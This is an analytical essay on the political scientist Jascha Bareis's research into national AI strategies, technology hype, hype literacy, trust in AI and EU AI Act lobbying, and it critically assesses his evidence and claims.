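# Jascha Bareis on national AI strategies, trust in AI and AI hype

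## Who Jascha Bareis is and the ideas he works with

Jascha Bareis is a political scientist at the University of Fribourg in Switzerland who studies how governments, companies and researchers talk about artificial intelligence. His best-known work, *Talking AI into Being*, written with Christian Katzenbach and published online in 2021, compares the AI strategies of China, the United States, France and Germany. He has since written about what it means to trust an AI system (2024), about how ChatGPT became a sensation (2026) and, with two colleagues, about the academic literature on AI as a threat to human existence (2026). In all of these studies, he examines how talk about AI's future affects the present, before anyone can know whether the forecasts are right. He works with an idea from older research on technology, that such talk influences money, laws and public attention, and can do so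 even if the forecasts turn out to be wrong.

Bareis studied liberal arts and sciences at University College Maastricht from 2012 to 2015, with a semester in Hong Kong, and then political theory at Goethe University Frankfurt and the Technical University of Darmstadt until 2019. He went on to work at the Institute for Technology Assessment and Systems Analysis (ITAS) in Karlsruhe, and was also an associate of the Humboldt Institute for Internet and Society (HIIG) in Berlin. ITAS dates his doctoral thesis, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race*, to 28 March 2025. He has since left Karlsruhe, although many author notes and web profiles still list him there. His HIIG profile, *Jascha Bareis, Dr*, lists him as a former associate and as senior researcher at Fribourg's Human-IST institute. Besides civilian AI, he studies autonomous weapons, and he and Thomas Christian Bächle edited a book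 on them in 2025.

### Technology assessment

His years in Karlsruhe explain much of his approach. ITAS does technology assessment, which studies the possible social effects of a technology to advise policymakers and the public. A new technology has had few effects yet, so an assessor can try to forecast them but will often be wrong.

Vision assessment, a branch of the field, avoids this problem by studying the pictures of the future that engineers, firms, ministries and campaigners are circulating today. Its practitioners ask who put a vision forward, whose wishes it expresses, what it omits and how people act on it. They can answer these questions from documents and interviews because the vision exists now, even if the future it depicts never comes. Maximilian Roßmann, one of Bareis's co-authors, used this approach at ITAS to study 3D printing, microalgae as food and nuclear waste management.

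Scholars disagree about whether so much attention to visions is healthy. In a 2007 debate about the ethics of nanotechnology, Alfred Nordmann warned of "tunnel visions", arguing that speculation about remote futures takes attention and ethical effort away from more pressing problems. Armin Grunwald argued in 2010 that public debate about such visions makes them available to the people who develop the technology, and that this benefit can outweigh the danger. Others want technology assessors to use visions themselves to promote democracy or sustainable development. In *Technology hypes*, their introduction to a special issue of the technology assessment journal TATuP, Bareis, Roßmann and Bordignon (2023) describe this dispute and leave open when using visions this way becomes inappropriate.

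### Sociotechnical imaginaries

Bareis uses the term sociotechnical imaginary for a shared, publicly performed vision of a desirable society to be reached through science and technology. States often back these visions, and a vision on which a state builds its policy matters more than one engineer's. Jasanoff and Kim (2009) introduced the term in *Containing the Atom*, which compares nuclear power in the United States and South Korea.

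The United States and South Korea had both long linked nuclear power with nationhood, but in different ways. The American state presented itself as the responsible regulator of a technology that might get out of control and so needed "containment". In South Korea the dominant idea was "atoms for development", which the state imported and then worked into its own scientific, technological and political practices. Jasanoff and Kim use these ideas to explain why the two countries responded differently to the accidents at Three Mile Island and Chernobyl and to the spread of the anti-nuclear movement. Because the technology was the same in both countries, nuclear physics cannot explain the contrast. Bareis and Katzenbach later based their study of national AI strategies on the same kind of comparison.

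In 2015, Jasanoff redefined imaginaries as "collectively held, institutionally stabilised, and publicly performed visions of desirable futures", which corporations, social movements and professional bodies could hold as well as nations, as Hendriks, Karhunmaa and Delvenne (2025) recount in *Shaping the future*. According to the Harvard Program on Science, Technology and Society's *Frequently Asked Questions about Sociotechnical Imaginaries*, a persuasive person's vision becomes an imaginary only once other people adopt it and start working to realise it. A policy agenda is more explicit than an imaginary and more tied to a particular issue. The Harvard researchers explain in *The Sociotechnical Imaginaries Project* that governments find imaginaries useful because an imagined future helps justify new spending on science, and scientific advances then reaffirm the state's standing as a steward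 of the public good.

The concept has become very popular, perhaps too popular. Hendriks and colleagues found 1,823 publications that cited its two founding texts by December 2021. They considered 612 articles closely and kept only half, mostly because the rest mentioned imaginaries in passing. They also warn that scholars can apply the concept repeatedly at the expense of deeper analysis. Government documents raise a more specific problem, because imaginaries are supposed to be "collectively held". A national strategy is good evidence of the vision a government performs in public, but it cannot show whether engineers, officials or voters share that vision.

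### How a promise becomes a requirement

Imaginaries change slowly in the background. Bareis draws on the sociology of expectations to explain how a particular forecast changes what people do next. Innovation scholars developed this field around the turn of the century and founded the Expectations Network in 2002. *The sociology of expectations in science and technology* (Borup, Brown and colleagues, 2006) introduced a journal issue on the subject. The field starts from the idea that promises matter most when there are the fewest results to show. Brown and Michael (2003), in *A Sociology of Expectations*, point to technologies that need continued investment even though they have not reached the market and nobody has shown that they are useful.

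Harro van Lente and Arie Rip argued in 1998 that stories about a coming technology give people roles to fill and requirements to meet. In an invented example, a research group announces that a new battery could double the range of electric cars within ten years. A ministry finds this credible and opens a funding programme. Because public money needs justification, the programme has milestones, which the group must meet. Carmakers start to plan models around the longer range, rival laboratories apply for the same funds, and a laboratory working on something else has to explain why. Many people are now obliged to help make the battery happen, though none of them needed proof that it works.

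Bareis calls a statement performative when it helps to bring about the future it describes, for instance by attracting money or justifying a law. Making Science Public's *Promises, promises, promises* (2017), a blog post on this literature, explains how a future that does not yet exist can seem to affect the present. People portray a future, others act on the portrayal by investing, and their actions help to bring that future about. According to a founding article of the field, quoted in the post, the first thing expectations achieve is "attracting the interest of necessary allies".

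A performative promise need not come true. The Expectations Network's *About the network* observes that early hypes are often vastly disproportionate to the eventual results. The battery announcement could create a programme, several careers and a half-built factory without ever producing the battery. Calling a promise performative is also a causal claim, which needs evidence. A ministry that funds batteries after hearing the promise might have funded them anyway because of oil prices, so the sequence suggests that the promise had an effect but doesn't prove it.

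Lock-in occurs when earlier promises, spending and institutions make it hard to leave a chosen technological path. Joly and Le Renard (2021) link it to the fact that technological promises may take decades to materialise. Over that time, investment becomes harder to reverse, and promoters have to keep their audiences convinced, which tempts them to oversell. When results come later than expected, a cycle of hype and disappointment can follow.

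Bareis and colleagues are more interested in how lock-in affects knowledge. People who have made bold claims are under pressure to deliver, and their organisations become reluctant to acknowledge or share what the social scientist Steve Rayner called "uncomfortable knowledge". In the battery case, the engineer who notices that the cells degrade after a year has good reasons to keep quiet. Bareis and his co-authors still consider the exchange of unproven hopes and fears indispensable, because without it organisations could not plan together and societies could not debate a technology before it arrives.

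### What Bareis means by hype

The 2023 definition of hype is more exact than the everyday sense of loud marketing. To call a technology "hype" is to say that attention to it and confidence in it rise and then fall, and to question whether people are reacting inappropriately, given the circumstances. The word therefore also guides action by suggesting that somebody should react differently. Bareis and colleagues see several harms if nobody does: bad policy, misdirected money, neglect of social consequences that deserve more study, and damage to trust in science.

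Hype differs from an imaginary mainly in its relation to time. Bareis and colleagues borrow the Greek rhetorical term *kairos*, the opportune moment for action. "Hypers", their word for the people who drive a hype, stress what will be lost by waiting and urge their followers to act at once. An imaginary can persist in the background of a country's politics for decades while hypes about particular devices come and go.

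The best-known model of this movement is the hype cycle of the consulting firm Gartner, a curve that climbs to a "peak of inflated expectations", drops into a "trough of disillusionment" and levels out on a "plateau of productivity". Rip dismissed it as a "folk theory". Bareis and colleagues agree that the curve lacks empirical validation and has a weak theoretical basis, and they note that people still use it to make forecasts look scientific. Their own definition keeps the rise and fall but drops the plateau. Researchers can trace the movement by counting newspaper articles, social media posts, citations or patents. But the definition is much easier to apply afterwards, because calling a technology hype while attention is still rising also means forecasting that attention will fall.

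Hype in this sense also differs from a false claim. The main historical example in *Expanding Hype Literacy to Protect Democracy* (Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis, 2025) is the dot-com boom. Annual venture capital investment rose from $1.5 billion in 1994 to $90 billion in 2000, and much of it went to internet firms without revenue. The NASDAQ, the American exchange for technology shares, rose fivefold between 1995 and March 2000 and had lost 78% of its value by late 2002. The boom's central promise, that the web would change business, communication and entertainment, was broadly correct, but investors were too confident in particular companies and in too much of a hurry.

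Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis also argue that hypers are indifferent to whether what they say is true, rather than exactly lying, because a compelling story brings in funding. As evidence, they cite start-up manuals that recommend "fake it until you make it" and training programmes that teach founders to exaggerate the size of their market and the readiness of their product. Bareis and colleagues cite Cynthia Selin's finding, from research on nanotechnology, that scientists too use certain visions to win money or legitimacy from politicians while readily rejecting those visions among themselves.

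Bareis is less consistent about whether hype is intentional. The 2025 article says that hype is "never accidental" and that technology companies and their chief executives craft it strategically. In Hendrix (2026), *How to Study the Phenomenon of Tech Hype*, a podcast interview, Bareis says that "you cannot hype alone" and describes journalists who want clicks and social media users who share posts as amplifiers who may not realise their role. The two views are compatible if a company plans the launch of a hype but only partly controls its spread. "Never accidental" is still too strong, because start-up training shows that the industry rewards exaggeration but does not show that somebody designed each wave of excitement.

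### Hype literacy

Andreu Belsunces Gonçalves, a sociologist of design and technology at the Open University of Catalonia, founded the Hype Studies group with Bareis and others. The group began at a conference in 2024. They call the ability to recognise hype as a political instrument "hype literacy". Someone with this skill understands that people who hype a technology also promote an ideology, certain companies and one of several possible futures, and asks who profits and who is left out. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis think a lack of hype literacy does harm in two ways. Poorly informed people lose savings to insiders, as latecomers to cryptocurrency schemes did. Hype also spreads what they call cyberlibertarianism, the belief that free markets order society better than a democratic state, which makes regulation look like an obstacle to progress.

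In April 2026 Bareis, Belsunces Gonçalves and two partners from German media organisations turned the idea into a free online course. Human-IST's *Hype Literacy Toolkit* (2026) lists six rules for anyone reporting on a technology:

- Check whether the sources are mostly people who gain if the technology succeeds.
- Do not take your own experience of a product for the average user's.
- Ask who benefits from presenting the technology in a certain way.
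- Notice whom the coverage calls an "expert" and whom a mere "critic".
- Ask who is making a prediction, what stake they have in it and what data support it.
- Find out what became of similar claims about earlier technologies.

These are sensible habits for a reporter, but three of the six, and half of the fifth, test the speaker rather than the claim, and a company can profit from a true forecast. Belsunces Gonçalves and Bareis run into this limit when they call artificial general intelligence, roughly AI that matches people across all kinds of mental work, a myth. They say this because it "has been repeatedly considered unachievable" with large language models, the technology behind chatbots. Studying who benefits from the opposite view can't establish what the technology can do. Hendrix raised this problem in the interview, asking how the study of hype keeps up with real advances. Bareis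 did not answer directly, but suggested a good question to put to a minister. He said one should first ask what problem AI is there to solve, and whether it creates new ones, such as deepfakes, that policymakers then have to deal with.

Bareis is more open about another difficulty, which is that a critic who attacks a sensational claim also gives it more publicity and uses up attention that could have gone to older, duller problems. He told Hendrix that his group was still working out how to avoid this. The 2023 article's one practical suggestion is that policymakers work through several scenarios of their own, including some that start from neglected points of view, so that they need not follow every trend. Bareis's more ambitious hope is for a "hype observatory" that would track who gets to speak, spot the triggers of hype early and warn policymakers when expectations have no plausible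 basis. Its staff would have to judge plausibility when evidence is scarcest. In 2023, Bareis and colleagues offered only the philosopher Adam Auch's advice for making that judgement, which is that there is no checklist and one can only train a sense of proportion.

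## How four governments wrote about AI

Governments began publishing AI strategies in 2016. In *Global AI race* (2018), Bareis and Katzenbach compared the plans of France, the United States and China. President Emmanuel Macron had promised €1.5 billion for AI during his term. The first Trump administration was loosening rules on self-driving cars and drones. Chinese planners wanted their country to lead the world in AI by 2030.

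Three years later, Bareis and Katzenbach (2021) added Germany in *Talking AI into Being* and focused less on budgets and laws than on how governments argue that their countries need AI. They conclude that four very different governments make almost the same argument but use it to justify very different futures.

### Fourteen documents

The study covers 14 documents, five from the United States and three each from Germany, France and China. The four countries have leading AI companies and influence well beyond their borders, and their strategies had attracted international attention. Bareis and Katzenbach included any document that a government in office between 2016 and 2020 officially published as an AI strategy, if it contained some measures for steering AI. They made an exception for the Biden administration, which took office in 2021.

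This rule produced a mixed collection. The Chinese documents are a national development plan, a three-year action plan and a white paper on technical standards. The French ones are a speech by Macron, a report by the mathematician and member of parliament Cédric Villani, and a government web page. The German documents include official comments on an EU white paper, and the American ones include a summary of a White House meeting with industry. Some differences between countries may only be differences between kinds of document, since a president addressing the Collège de France will speak more grandly than a ministry commenting on an EU white paper.

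Three reports that the Obama administration published in late 2016 also met the rule, but they are not among the 14. In their 2018 article, Bareis and Katzenbach called these reports thorough and noted their attention to fairness, safety and international cooperation. Without them, the study's "American" vision is largely that of the first Trump administration. Four of the five American documents date from that term, and the fifth concerns a research task force under Biden.

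Bareis and Katzenbach first read all the documents closely, regardless of country, and noted the main themes. They then grouped these into rhetorical "building blocks" found in all four countries' documents: inevitability, necessity, uncertainty and leadership. Finally, they worked out how the blocks fit together into a story that leads to each country's own imaginary. They report no counts, no check by a second coder and no systematic search for counterexamples. Their quotations show that the themes occur, but not how much space they take up in a long plan.

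### The argument the governments share

Some officials present AI as a break with everything before it, as in the Chinese government's forecast that AI "will profoundly change human society and life and change the world". Others present it as a continuation of their country's past achievements. At the White House meeting in 2018, Michael Kratsios, one of Trump's technology advisers, recalled that "American oil fueled world industries" before he turned to machine learning. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that the two versions have the same effect. If AI is a complete break, past experience is no guide to it, and if it continues a long line of progress, its arrival was inevitable. In both cases AI seems to develop on its own, and readers lose sight of the companies, investors and officials whose decisions produce it.

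The governments also invoke competition to present AI as necessary as well as inevitable. The German government wrote in its High-Tech Strategy that in this phase of digitalisation "the fast beat the slow". Bareis and Katzenbach find that such sentences rest on the idea that a lead in AI brings economic strength, which keeps a society secure. By this reasoning, falling behind in AI endangers the whole social order.

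The last step gives politicians a role again, because nobody knows whether AI will bring prosperity or mass unemployment and somebody has to steer. Macron offered himself, saying "you can count on me". The Chinese government called for stronger organisational leadership, while Kratsios wanted industry, universities and government to share the task. Fear of a catastrophe helps politicians by making people accept unpopular measures, and hope for a golden age may keep people from asking about its drawbacks.

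Bareis and Katzenbach point out that this call for leadership conflicts with the claim that AI is inevitable, since there is little to steer if AI is coming whatever anyone does. They think the contradiction helps politicians, who can first describe an overwhelming force and then offer to master it. A more charitable reading is that no single country can stop AI, because others would go on building it, but each can still decide how to use it at home. That position is consistent as long as the competition is real.

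The four strategies may also be alike because a ministry that wants money for any technology will call it important and urgent and offer to take charge. Bareis and Katzenbach suggest that their scheme might also fit nanotechnology, quantum computing and bioengineering, but say this would have to be checked. If the scheme does fit them, the findings are mainly about how governments write strategies, with AI as one example.

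The pattern is common in Europe. Bucher, Castelló and Fieseler (2026), in *Normative Entrainment through Affect in National Artificial Intelligence Strategies*, read 22 strategies from the European Economic Area and found a similar mix of fear, hope, urgency and calls for leadership. They also observed three committees drafting such strategies over six months and conducted three interviews. From these they conclude that drafters make the appeals deliberately, with the wider public in mind as well as officials. Observations and interviews are better evidence of intention than published texts, but Bucher and colleagues did not measure how readers felt or what they did in response. One Norwegian research project supported both this work and the 2021 study, so the two are not entirely independent.

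### Four futures for AI

The governments differ much more in what they want AI for. The German government concentrates on manufacturing, under the label "AI made in Germany", and links AI to constitutional values such as freedom and self-determination. Macron invoked Descartes and Prometheus, spoke of AI as a means to human progress, and warned of an "Orwellian syndrome" in which technology becomes a form of control. The French web page lists early detection of disease and zero-emission transport among the country's aims.

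American officials under Trump described AI as a tool to "empower the American worker" and promised to remove barriers to innovation. In their vision, AI stands for free enterprise and national greatness, and Bareis and Katzenbach find the same patriotism in the Biden administration. The Chinese government hoped to use AI to improve what it calls social governance. It wanted AI to give early warning of trouble and to "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner". Bareis and Katzenbach interpret this as a vision of social order in which citizens are constantly monitored and adjust their behaviour.

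These portraits are simpler than the strategies themselves. In 2018 Bareis and Katzenbach described a Chinese strategy that combined party control with a large commercial programme. It set a target of €130 billion for the AI market by 2030 and even specified how precise the stabilisers of consumer drones had to be. They also listed defence and security among the four priority sectors of the Villani report. The later study gives industry only a small place in the Chinese vision and leaves defence out of the French one. The contrast between a humanist France and a controlling China partly results from these omissions.

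A national strategy can also hide disagreement within a country. For *Negotiating AI(s) futures* (2026, first published in 2025), Richter, Katzenbach and Zeng interviewed 12 experts in Germany, 18 in the United States and 10 in China, and found three main visions in each country. In Germany, government bodies, industry associations and NGOs want well-regulated innovation that protects digital sovereignty. Academics, with support from NGOs and parts of industry, insist that AI is a tool under human control. Other industry groups and unions put cooperation first and find the European rules too general.

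In the United States, the government and companies promote a race for dominance, while many academics, NGOs and journalists reject the idea that AI has a will of its own. One interviewee said "AI will do nothing" and compared it to a hammer. Chinese interviewees often praised AI as a remedy for social problems, but many also complained that the industry is restless and chases quick profits.

Katzenbach worked on both studies, so he helped to complicate his own earlier account. Richter and colleagues heard much of the official story again in their interviews, especially the idea of a race, but many people who work on AI do not accept that its course is inevitable. The article lists government among the sectors covered, but its table of interviewees has no column for government, and nobody from Chinese media or NGOs took part. The interviews also took place after the release of ChatGPT, years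 after most of the strategies were published, so some of the disagreement may be new.

### How real is the race?

If countries really are racing, a government that writes about competition may simply be describing its situation. Chinese experts told Richter and colleagues that their industry depends on foreign chips and that China would struggle to make its own. This is partly because of American export controls on advanced chips, which are more than rhetoric, since they cost American firms sales. Bareis and Katzenbach do not examine whether the claims about competition are true. They follow the communication scholar Vincent Mosco, for whom myths are "neither true nor false, but living or dead". That is a good way to find out why a story appeals to people, but it cannot show whether a government could safely ignore the race.

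A later study suggests that the race may be partly real and partly a product of such stories. In *Great power competition for global leadership in artificial intelligence (AI)*, Landwehr-Matlé, Oppermann and Lambach (2026) compared government documents from the United States, China and the EU. They expect the race between the United States and China to intensify and see the EU as more of a bystander, though it hopes to lead on norms and standards. They also suggest that states may be competing for status. Because status depends on what governments believe about one another, a government that announces a race in its strategy could help to start one.

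### From promises to lock-in

The most ambitious claim in *Talking AI into Being* is that a strategy can eventually lead to lock-in. Once a government has backed its announced direction with money, principles and rules, officials set up projects and organisations that depend on that direction, and politicians stake their reputations on its success.

Bareis and Katzenbach write in the body of the article that the process "might even lead to lock-in effects down the road". They expect resistance and setbacks, from patent disputes to the fall of governments. In the abstract, however, they attribute "a performative lock-in function" to the strategies, as if the effect were already established.

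The study cannot show which version is right, because Bareis and Katzenbach did not trace budgets or outcomes. They would have needed to find out how much each government spent, whether spending changed after the strategy and what happened to those who favoured another course. Their earlier article gives a reason for caution, since it shows that a government can evidently announce a grand future and commit to little of it. They found a striking gap between the Villani report's many proposals and the few commitments in Macron's speech. Macron mentioned only two of the four priority sectors and did not take up a proposal to test state funding for retraining workers.

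### The state's competing aims and military AI

Bareis's doctoral thesis, *National Tech Rhetoric in a Global AI Race* (2025), helps explain why a strategy can contain so many conflicting aims. A government has to win elections, keep the economy growing, respect the constitution, maintain its military strength and listen to citizens. Drawing on the political sociologist Claus Offe, Bareis argues that it can balance these demands but never satisfy them all. Easier access to personal data, for example, helps start-ups but weakens privacy. He thinks people who work in technology assessment have neglected these pressures because they tend to picture the state as a parliament open to good arguments.

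In the thesis, Bareis also calls policymakers "victims and perpetrators" of AI hype, because they absorb bold promises from experts and the public and then add their own. His judgements about the technology, such as his remark that language models fail at the simplest arithmetic, are more dated.

He and Thomas Christian Bächle had already extended the comparison to military policy. In *"Autonomous weapons" as a geopolitical signifier in a national power play*, Bächle and Bareis (2022) examined 25 American and 13 Chinese documents, including position papers for UN talks on regulating autonomous weapons. Their most useful finding is that the Pentagon's definition of an autonomous weapon is so broad that it would cover Phalanx, a gun system that has defended ships against missiles since the 1980s. The definition includes any weapon that, once activated, can select and engage targets without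 further human intervention, so it doesn't single out newer weapons that learn and may behave unpredictably.

China's 2018 definition is so narrow that hardly any weapon could meet it, because it requires, among other things, that nobody can stop the weapon once it has started. Both definitions let a government join talks on regulation while continuing to develop the weapons it wants.

Bächle and Bareis also claim that the two states create this confusion on purpose, which is harder to prove from published papers. They acknowledge that they do not speak Chinese and relied on translated official documents. They cite a change of wording from "potential U.S. adversaries" to "U.S. competitors" as evidence of a tougher American line. But the change appears in briefing papers by the Congressional Research Service, which informs Congress and does not set policy, and "competitors" is, if anything,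 the milder word.

### Strategies since 2025

The scheme from 2021 fits the newest American strategy well. The second Trump administration published *Winning the Race: America's AI Action Plan* in July 2025. The plan presents AI as a break with the past, calling it an industrial revolution, an information revolution and a renaissance all at once. It also appeals to a proud legacy by recalling America's victory in the space race. As its title suggests, it treats AI as a competition, and it proposes to lead by cutting regulation, speeding up permits for data centres and exporting American AI systems to allies. The main danger it describes is losing to a rival, although it also calls for federal agencies to test advanced models for national security risks.

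European leaders use the language of a race too. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, said in February 2025 that the AI race was far from over, and two months later the Commission published its AI Continent Action Plan. The Commission still appeals to European values, but it now puts more emphasis on computing power, with up to five very large "AI gigafactories", and on simpler rules. In November 2025 it proposed postponing some duties under the EU AI Act. The action plan is EU policy, so it cannot show how the French and German visions have changed.

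Much more money is now involved, and more of it is private. Macron's €1.5 billion was a headline figure in 2018. In January 2025 Trump announced a $500 billion private investment in AI infrastructure, led by OpenAI, SoftBank and Oracle. The European Commission hopes to mobilise €200 billion from public and private sources. Bareis and Katzenbach described governments that back their own visions with massive resources. In the United States, companies now supply most of the money, while the government removes obstacles and lends its authority.

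American policy also offers a rough test of lock-in, because the presidency has changed hands repeatedly. The Obama administration's reports dealt with fairness and safety, while the first Trump administration left ethics and privacy out of its 2018 meeting with industry. Biden issued an order on safe and trustworthy AI in 2023, and Trump revoked it when he returned to office in January 2025. All of these administrations kept the aim of leading the world in AI.

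Each president could change his predecessor's rules and values quite easily, although Bareis and Katzenbach had expected the strategies to start countries on distinct paths. The ambition shared by all four governments did last. Earlier promises may have helped sustain it, but so may the growing usefulness of AI and spending by rivals.

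## Trust in AI and the hype around ChatGPT

European officials promise AI that is competitive and that people can trust. The EU and other bodies use the label "trustworthy AI" to group their ethical, legal and technical demands on AI systems. In *The trustification of AI* (2024), Bareis asks whether the phrase makes sense, since trust is a relation between people, whereas AI is a technical object. He tries to work out what one would have to examine to tell whether an AI system deserves trust, without judging any particular system.

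### Trust and reliability

In *Guest Blog* (2024), a short summary of the paper, Bareis compares a neighbour who looks after his cat with a "smart" cat toilet that cleans itself. Both can fail, but a cat owner may feel betrayed if the neighbour forgets to come, and not if the toilet jams.

Engineers would call a good cat toilet reliable, meaning it will probably do its job under given conditions for a stated time. Trustworthiness involves two parties and a task, so a neighbour may be trustworthy with a cat but not with a secret. Many philosophers think trust also depends on motives. Annette Baier linked it to goodwill and the possibility of betrayal, and Philip Nickel linked it to moral obligation. Karen Jones wrote that her old car is "reliable rather than trustworthy", because we can only trust things that have wills.

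If they are right, "trustworthy AI" looks like a mistake. The philosopher Thomas Metzinger, who helped write the EU's ethics guidelines for AI, called the idea "conceptual nonsense", as Krüger and Wilson (2022) recount in *The problem with trust*. He also worried that good, robust AI makes an untrustworthy company or government more effective at behaving unethically. Bareis agrees that reliability is not enough for trust, but he keeps the phrase and identifies four other features of people's dealings with AI that do involve trust.

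### Four dimensions of trust in AI

AI can appear to its users as a "quasi-other", a machine they experience and treat as if it were another person. Bareis's main example is ELIZA, a chatbot that Joseph Weizenbaum built in 1966. It imitated a psychotherapist by turning users' statements back into questions, and Weizenbaum was struck by how emotionally people responded. Because the program was so simple, Bareis concludes that the impression of another person comes largely from human imagination. People who confide in a machine give up some control and make themselves vulnerable, as they do when they trust a friend. Bareis complains that policymakers have hardly discussed which roles such machines should play in care, children's education or sexuality.

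Bareis finds some support in psychology. Everett, Claessens and colleagues reviewed research on trust in AI and conclude that such trust concerns morality as well as performance. People therefore apply moral standards to machines, although this doesn't establish whether they are right to do so.

A network of company leaders, engineers, low-paid data workers, platforms and officials stands behind the machine. Users cannot check them all, and Bareis doubts that more transparency would solve the problem. He cites a German study of personal AI assistants by König and colleagues (2022). Users valued an assistant that could explain itself, but this barely made up for having to pay €1.99 a month instead of nothing. Other research he cites suggests that people want a human to take part in sensitive decisions, but also that human overseers can trust a corrupted algorithm too much.

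The €1.99 result is weaker evidence than it looks. People may refuse to pay for transparency because they think they are entitled to it, and they might value an explanation more from a court than from a household assistant. But Bareis's conclusion does not depend on the price. Even a user who wanted to inspect the whole network would lack the time and skill, so somebody else has to do it.

That task falls to regulators, who also have to choose between conflicting values. Making a system easier to explain takes time and money and may reduce its performance. Removing information that stands in for gender or age can make a system less discriminatory but also less accurate, and some definitions of fairness are incompatible. Stricter privacy rules hurt companies whose business depends on data. Bareis sees these choices as a struggle between interests, which fits his view that the state faces demands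 it cannot all satisfy. He argues that people will distrust the outcome if they feel the regulator has secretly taken sides.

Trust in AI depends partly on the stories that shape what people expect from it. Governments that present AI as inevitable and as a cure for social problems may attract investment and public support, but they also risk making users feel deceived when the results disappoint.

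A simpler account is that people rely on the machine but trust or distrust the company that runs it. Much of Bareis's scheme fits this account, because people create networks, regulators and stories. Only the quasi-other requires anything like trust in the machine itself. The scheme is still useful as a list of places to look when trust fails, and Bareis presents it as a heuristic whose parts overlap.

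### Is "trustworthy AI" an empty phrase?

Bareis's sharpest criticism is that "trustworthy AI" is an "empty signifier", a term so vague that opposed groups can unite behind it. A manufacturer can read it as a call for robust products and a lawyer as a promise to protect rights, so both can support the same policy without settling their dispute. Bareis suspects that some politicians like the phrase for this reason, and he warns that trust will suffer if the public comes to see the phrase as a way to hide who holds power.

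To support the charge, he writes that "the entire EU regulatory framework lacks a single definition of trust". This is wrong if the framework includes the 2019 ethics guidelines by the European Commission's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which Bareis treats as its foundation. The guidelines' glossary defines trust, following the research literature, as a set of beliefs about another party's benevolence, competence, integrity and predictability, combined with a willingness to depend on that party when something is at risk. The entry also states that people do not usually ascribe trust to machines, and extends the idea to everyone involved in making and running a system.

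The claim does hold for the EU AI Act, the law that followed, which defines dozens of terms but not trust. A law can still work without defining trust if the duties it imposes are clear. The guidelines also give "trustworthy AI" some content by requiring AI to be lawful, ethical and robust, though they do not provide a rule for every case in which these aims conflict. Bareis's argument would be stronger if he said that the label postpones the hard choices, rather than that it is "completely underdefined".

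The phrase also has the fairly definite purpose of getting people to use AI. The Commission wrote in 2020 that trustworthiness is "a prerequisite for its uptake". Krüger and Wilson examined more than 100 academic, government and other publications and found that many treat the public's trust as a resource to extract, because machine learning needs large amounts of users' data. Authors who write this way can neglect to ask whether the systems deserve trust. Krüger and Wilson chose their texts selectively, so they can show that the attitude exists but not how common it is.

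### Lobbying and the AI Act

For Bareis, the negotiations over the AI Act show how a regulator can lose trust. He writes that in 2023 industry had 86% of the Commission's closed-door meetings on the Act, "73 out of 98 meetings". But 73 out of 98 is 74%. His source is *Byte by byte* (2023) by Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying. The group counted 97 meetings on AI held by senior Commission officials, of which 84 were with companies and trade associations, 12 with civil society groups and one with academics. These numbers support his percentage but not his count, and they cover meetings on AI in general, not only on the Act.

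Members of the European Parliament were somewhat less one-sided, holding 185 of their 277 reported meetings with industry. Meeting counts measure access rather than influence, so the documents that Corporate Europe Observatory obtained are more informative. Microsoft asked governments to remove references to independent experts from the rules for foundation models, the general-purpose systems behind chatbots. Meta sent governments a 134-page table with its own wording beside the drafts of the three EU institutions.

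The dispute over these models began in earnest in March 2023, when Parliament's two lead negotiators proposed to classify systems such as ChatGPT as high-risk. Parliament later chose lighter duties for foundation models, but that autumn France, Germany and Italy reportedly resisted even those. Bareis blames their resistance on an alliance between American companies and the European start-ups Mistral and Aleph Alpha, which had ties to politicians in Paris and Berlin. Lobbying probably mattered, but the French government also wanted a domestic AI industry and had its own reasons to resist strict rules.

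According to Bareis, industry reduced a binding assessment of fundamental rights to "mere transparency rules". *Byte by byte*, one of the two sources he cites for this, appeared while the negotiations were still under way, so it cannot document the final deal. His summary also understates the Act's requirements for the most powerful models. As Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) explains, providers of these models must take measures against cybersecurity risks, harmful manipulation, loss of human control and threats to fundamental rights. On 2 August 2026, the Commission gained the power to enforce these duties. Since then, chatbots have also had to be identified to users as AI, and deepfakes have had to be clearly labelled.

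Other parts of the Act have been weakened or at least delayed. Bareis observed that the Act addresses trust mainly through its rules for high-risk systems, whose providers must show, often through self-assessment, that they meet EU standards. An amending law, in force since 27 July 2026 according to Cooley's *Digital AI Omnibus Delays Key Deadlines, Introduces New Rules*, postponed these rules to December 2027 for some systems and to August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Until then, the Act's main procedure for certifying AI as trustworthy will not be binding. The Business & Human Rights Resource Centre (2026) reported that Corporate Europe Observatory and another campaign group, LobbyControl, again see the influence of large technology companies.

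The same amendment banned AI systems that generate intimate images of people without their consent or material depicting child sexual abuse. The ban has applied since 2 December 2026, according to *Digital Omnibus on Artificial Intelligence* by the Slovenian regulator AKOS. It partly addresses Bareis's complaint that lawmakers neglect the most intimate uses of AI. His question about machines as companions remains open, because people can become attached to a chatbot even when they know it is a machine.

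### If a companion company went bankrupt

A hypothetical example, not taken from Bareis, illustrates all four dimensions. A company that offers AI companions goes bankrupt. Its users have confided in characters that seemed like friends, and the company could now sell its records of those conversations to pay its debts.

A user who experienced the chatbot as a quasi-other was also dealing with a network of owners and creditors, and public authorities have to weigh privacy against the money a sale would bring. The promise of companionship gave users little reason to think about any of this. Reliability does not protect them, since the owner of a reliable chatbot can still sell the record of what they told it. But the case also fits the simpler account of trust, because the company, rather than the machine, can let them down.

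### How ChatGPT became a sensation

Expectations of AI rose sharply after OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Bareis (2026), in *Ask Me Anything*, tries to explain how this happened. He studied three bodies of material from November 2022 to August 2024:

- the websites of six chatbots, including archived versions: ChatGPT, Microsoft's Copilot, Google's Gemini, Meta AI, IBM's WatsonX and Mistral's Le Chat
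- posts, essays and other statements by 17 prominent men in technology, among them Sam Altman, Elon Musk, Bill Gates and the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton
- 86 articles from *The New York Times*, including interviews with some of these men

Bareis looked for metaphors, motifs and stories in the material and grouped them into four "building blocks" of the hype. The first was a misleading picture of what chatbots are. A language model produces likely sequences of words, but OpenAI's page invited people to "Ask me anything!", as if ChatGPT were a store of knowledge. Bareis calls this "strategic ignorance" and says providers failed to make the chatbots' limits clear. That is too sweeping, because OpenAI's launch announcement did warn that ChatGPT sometimes gave plausible but wrong answers.

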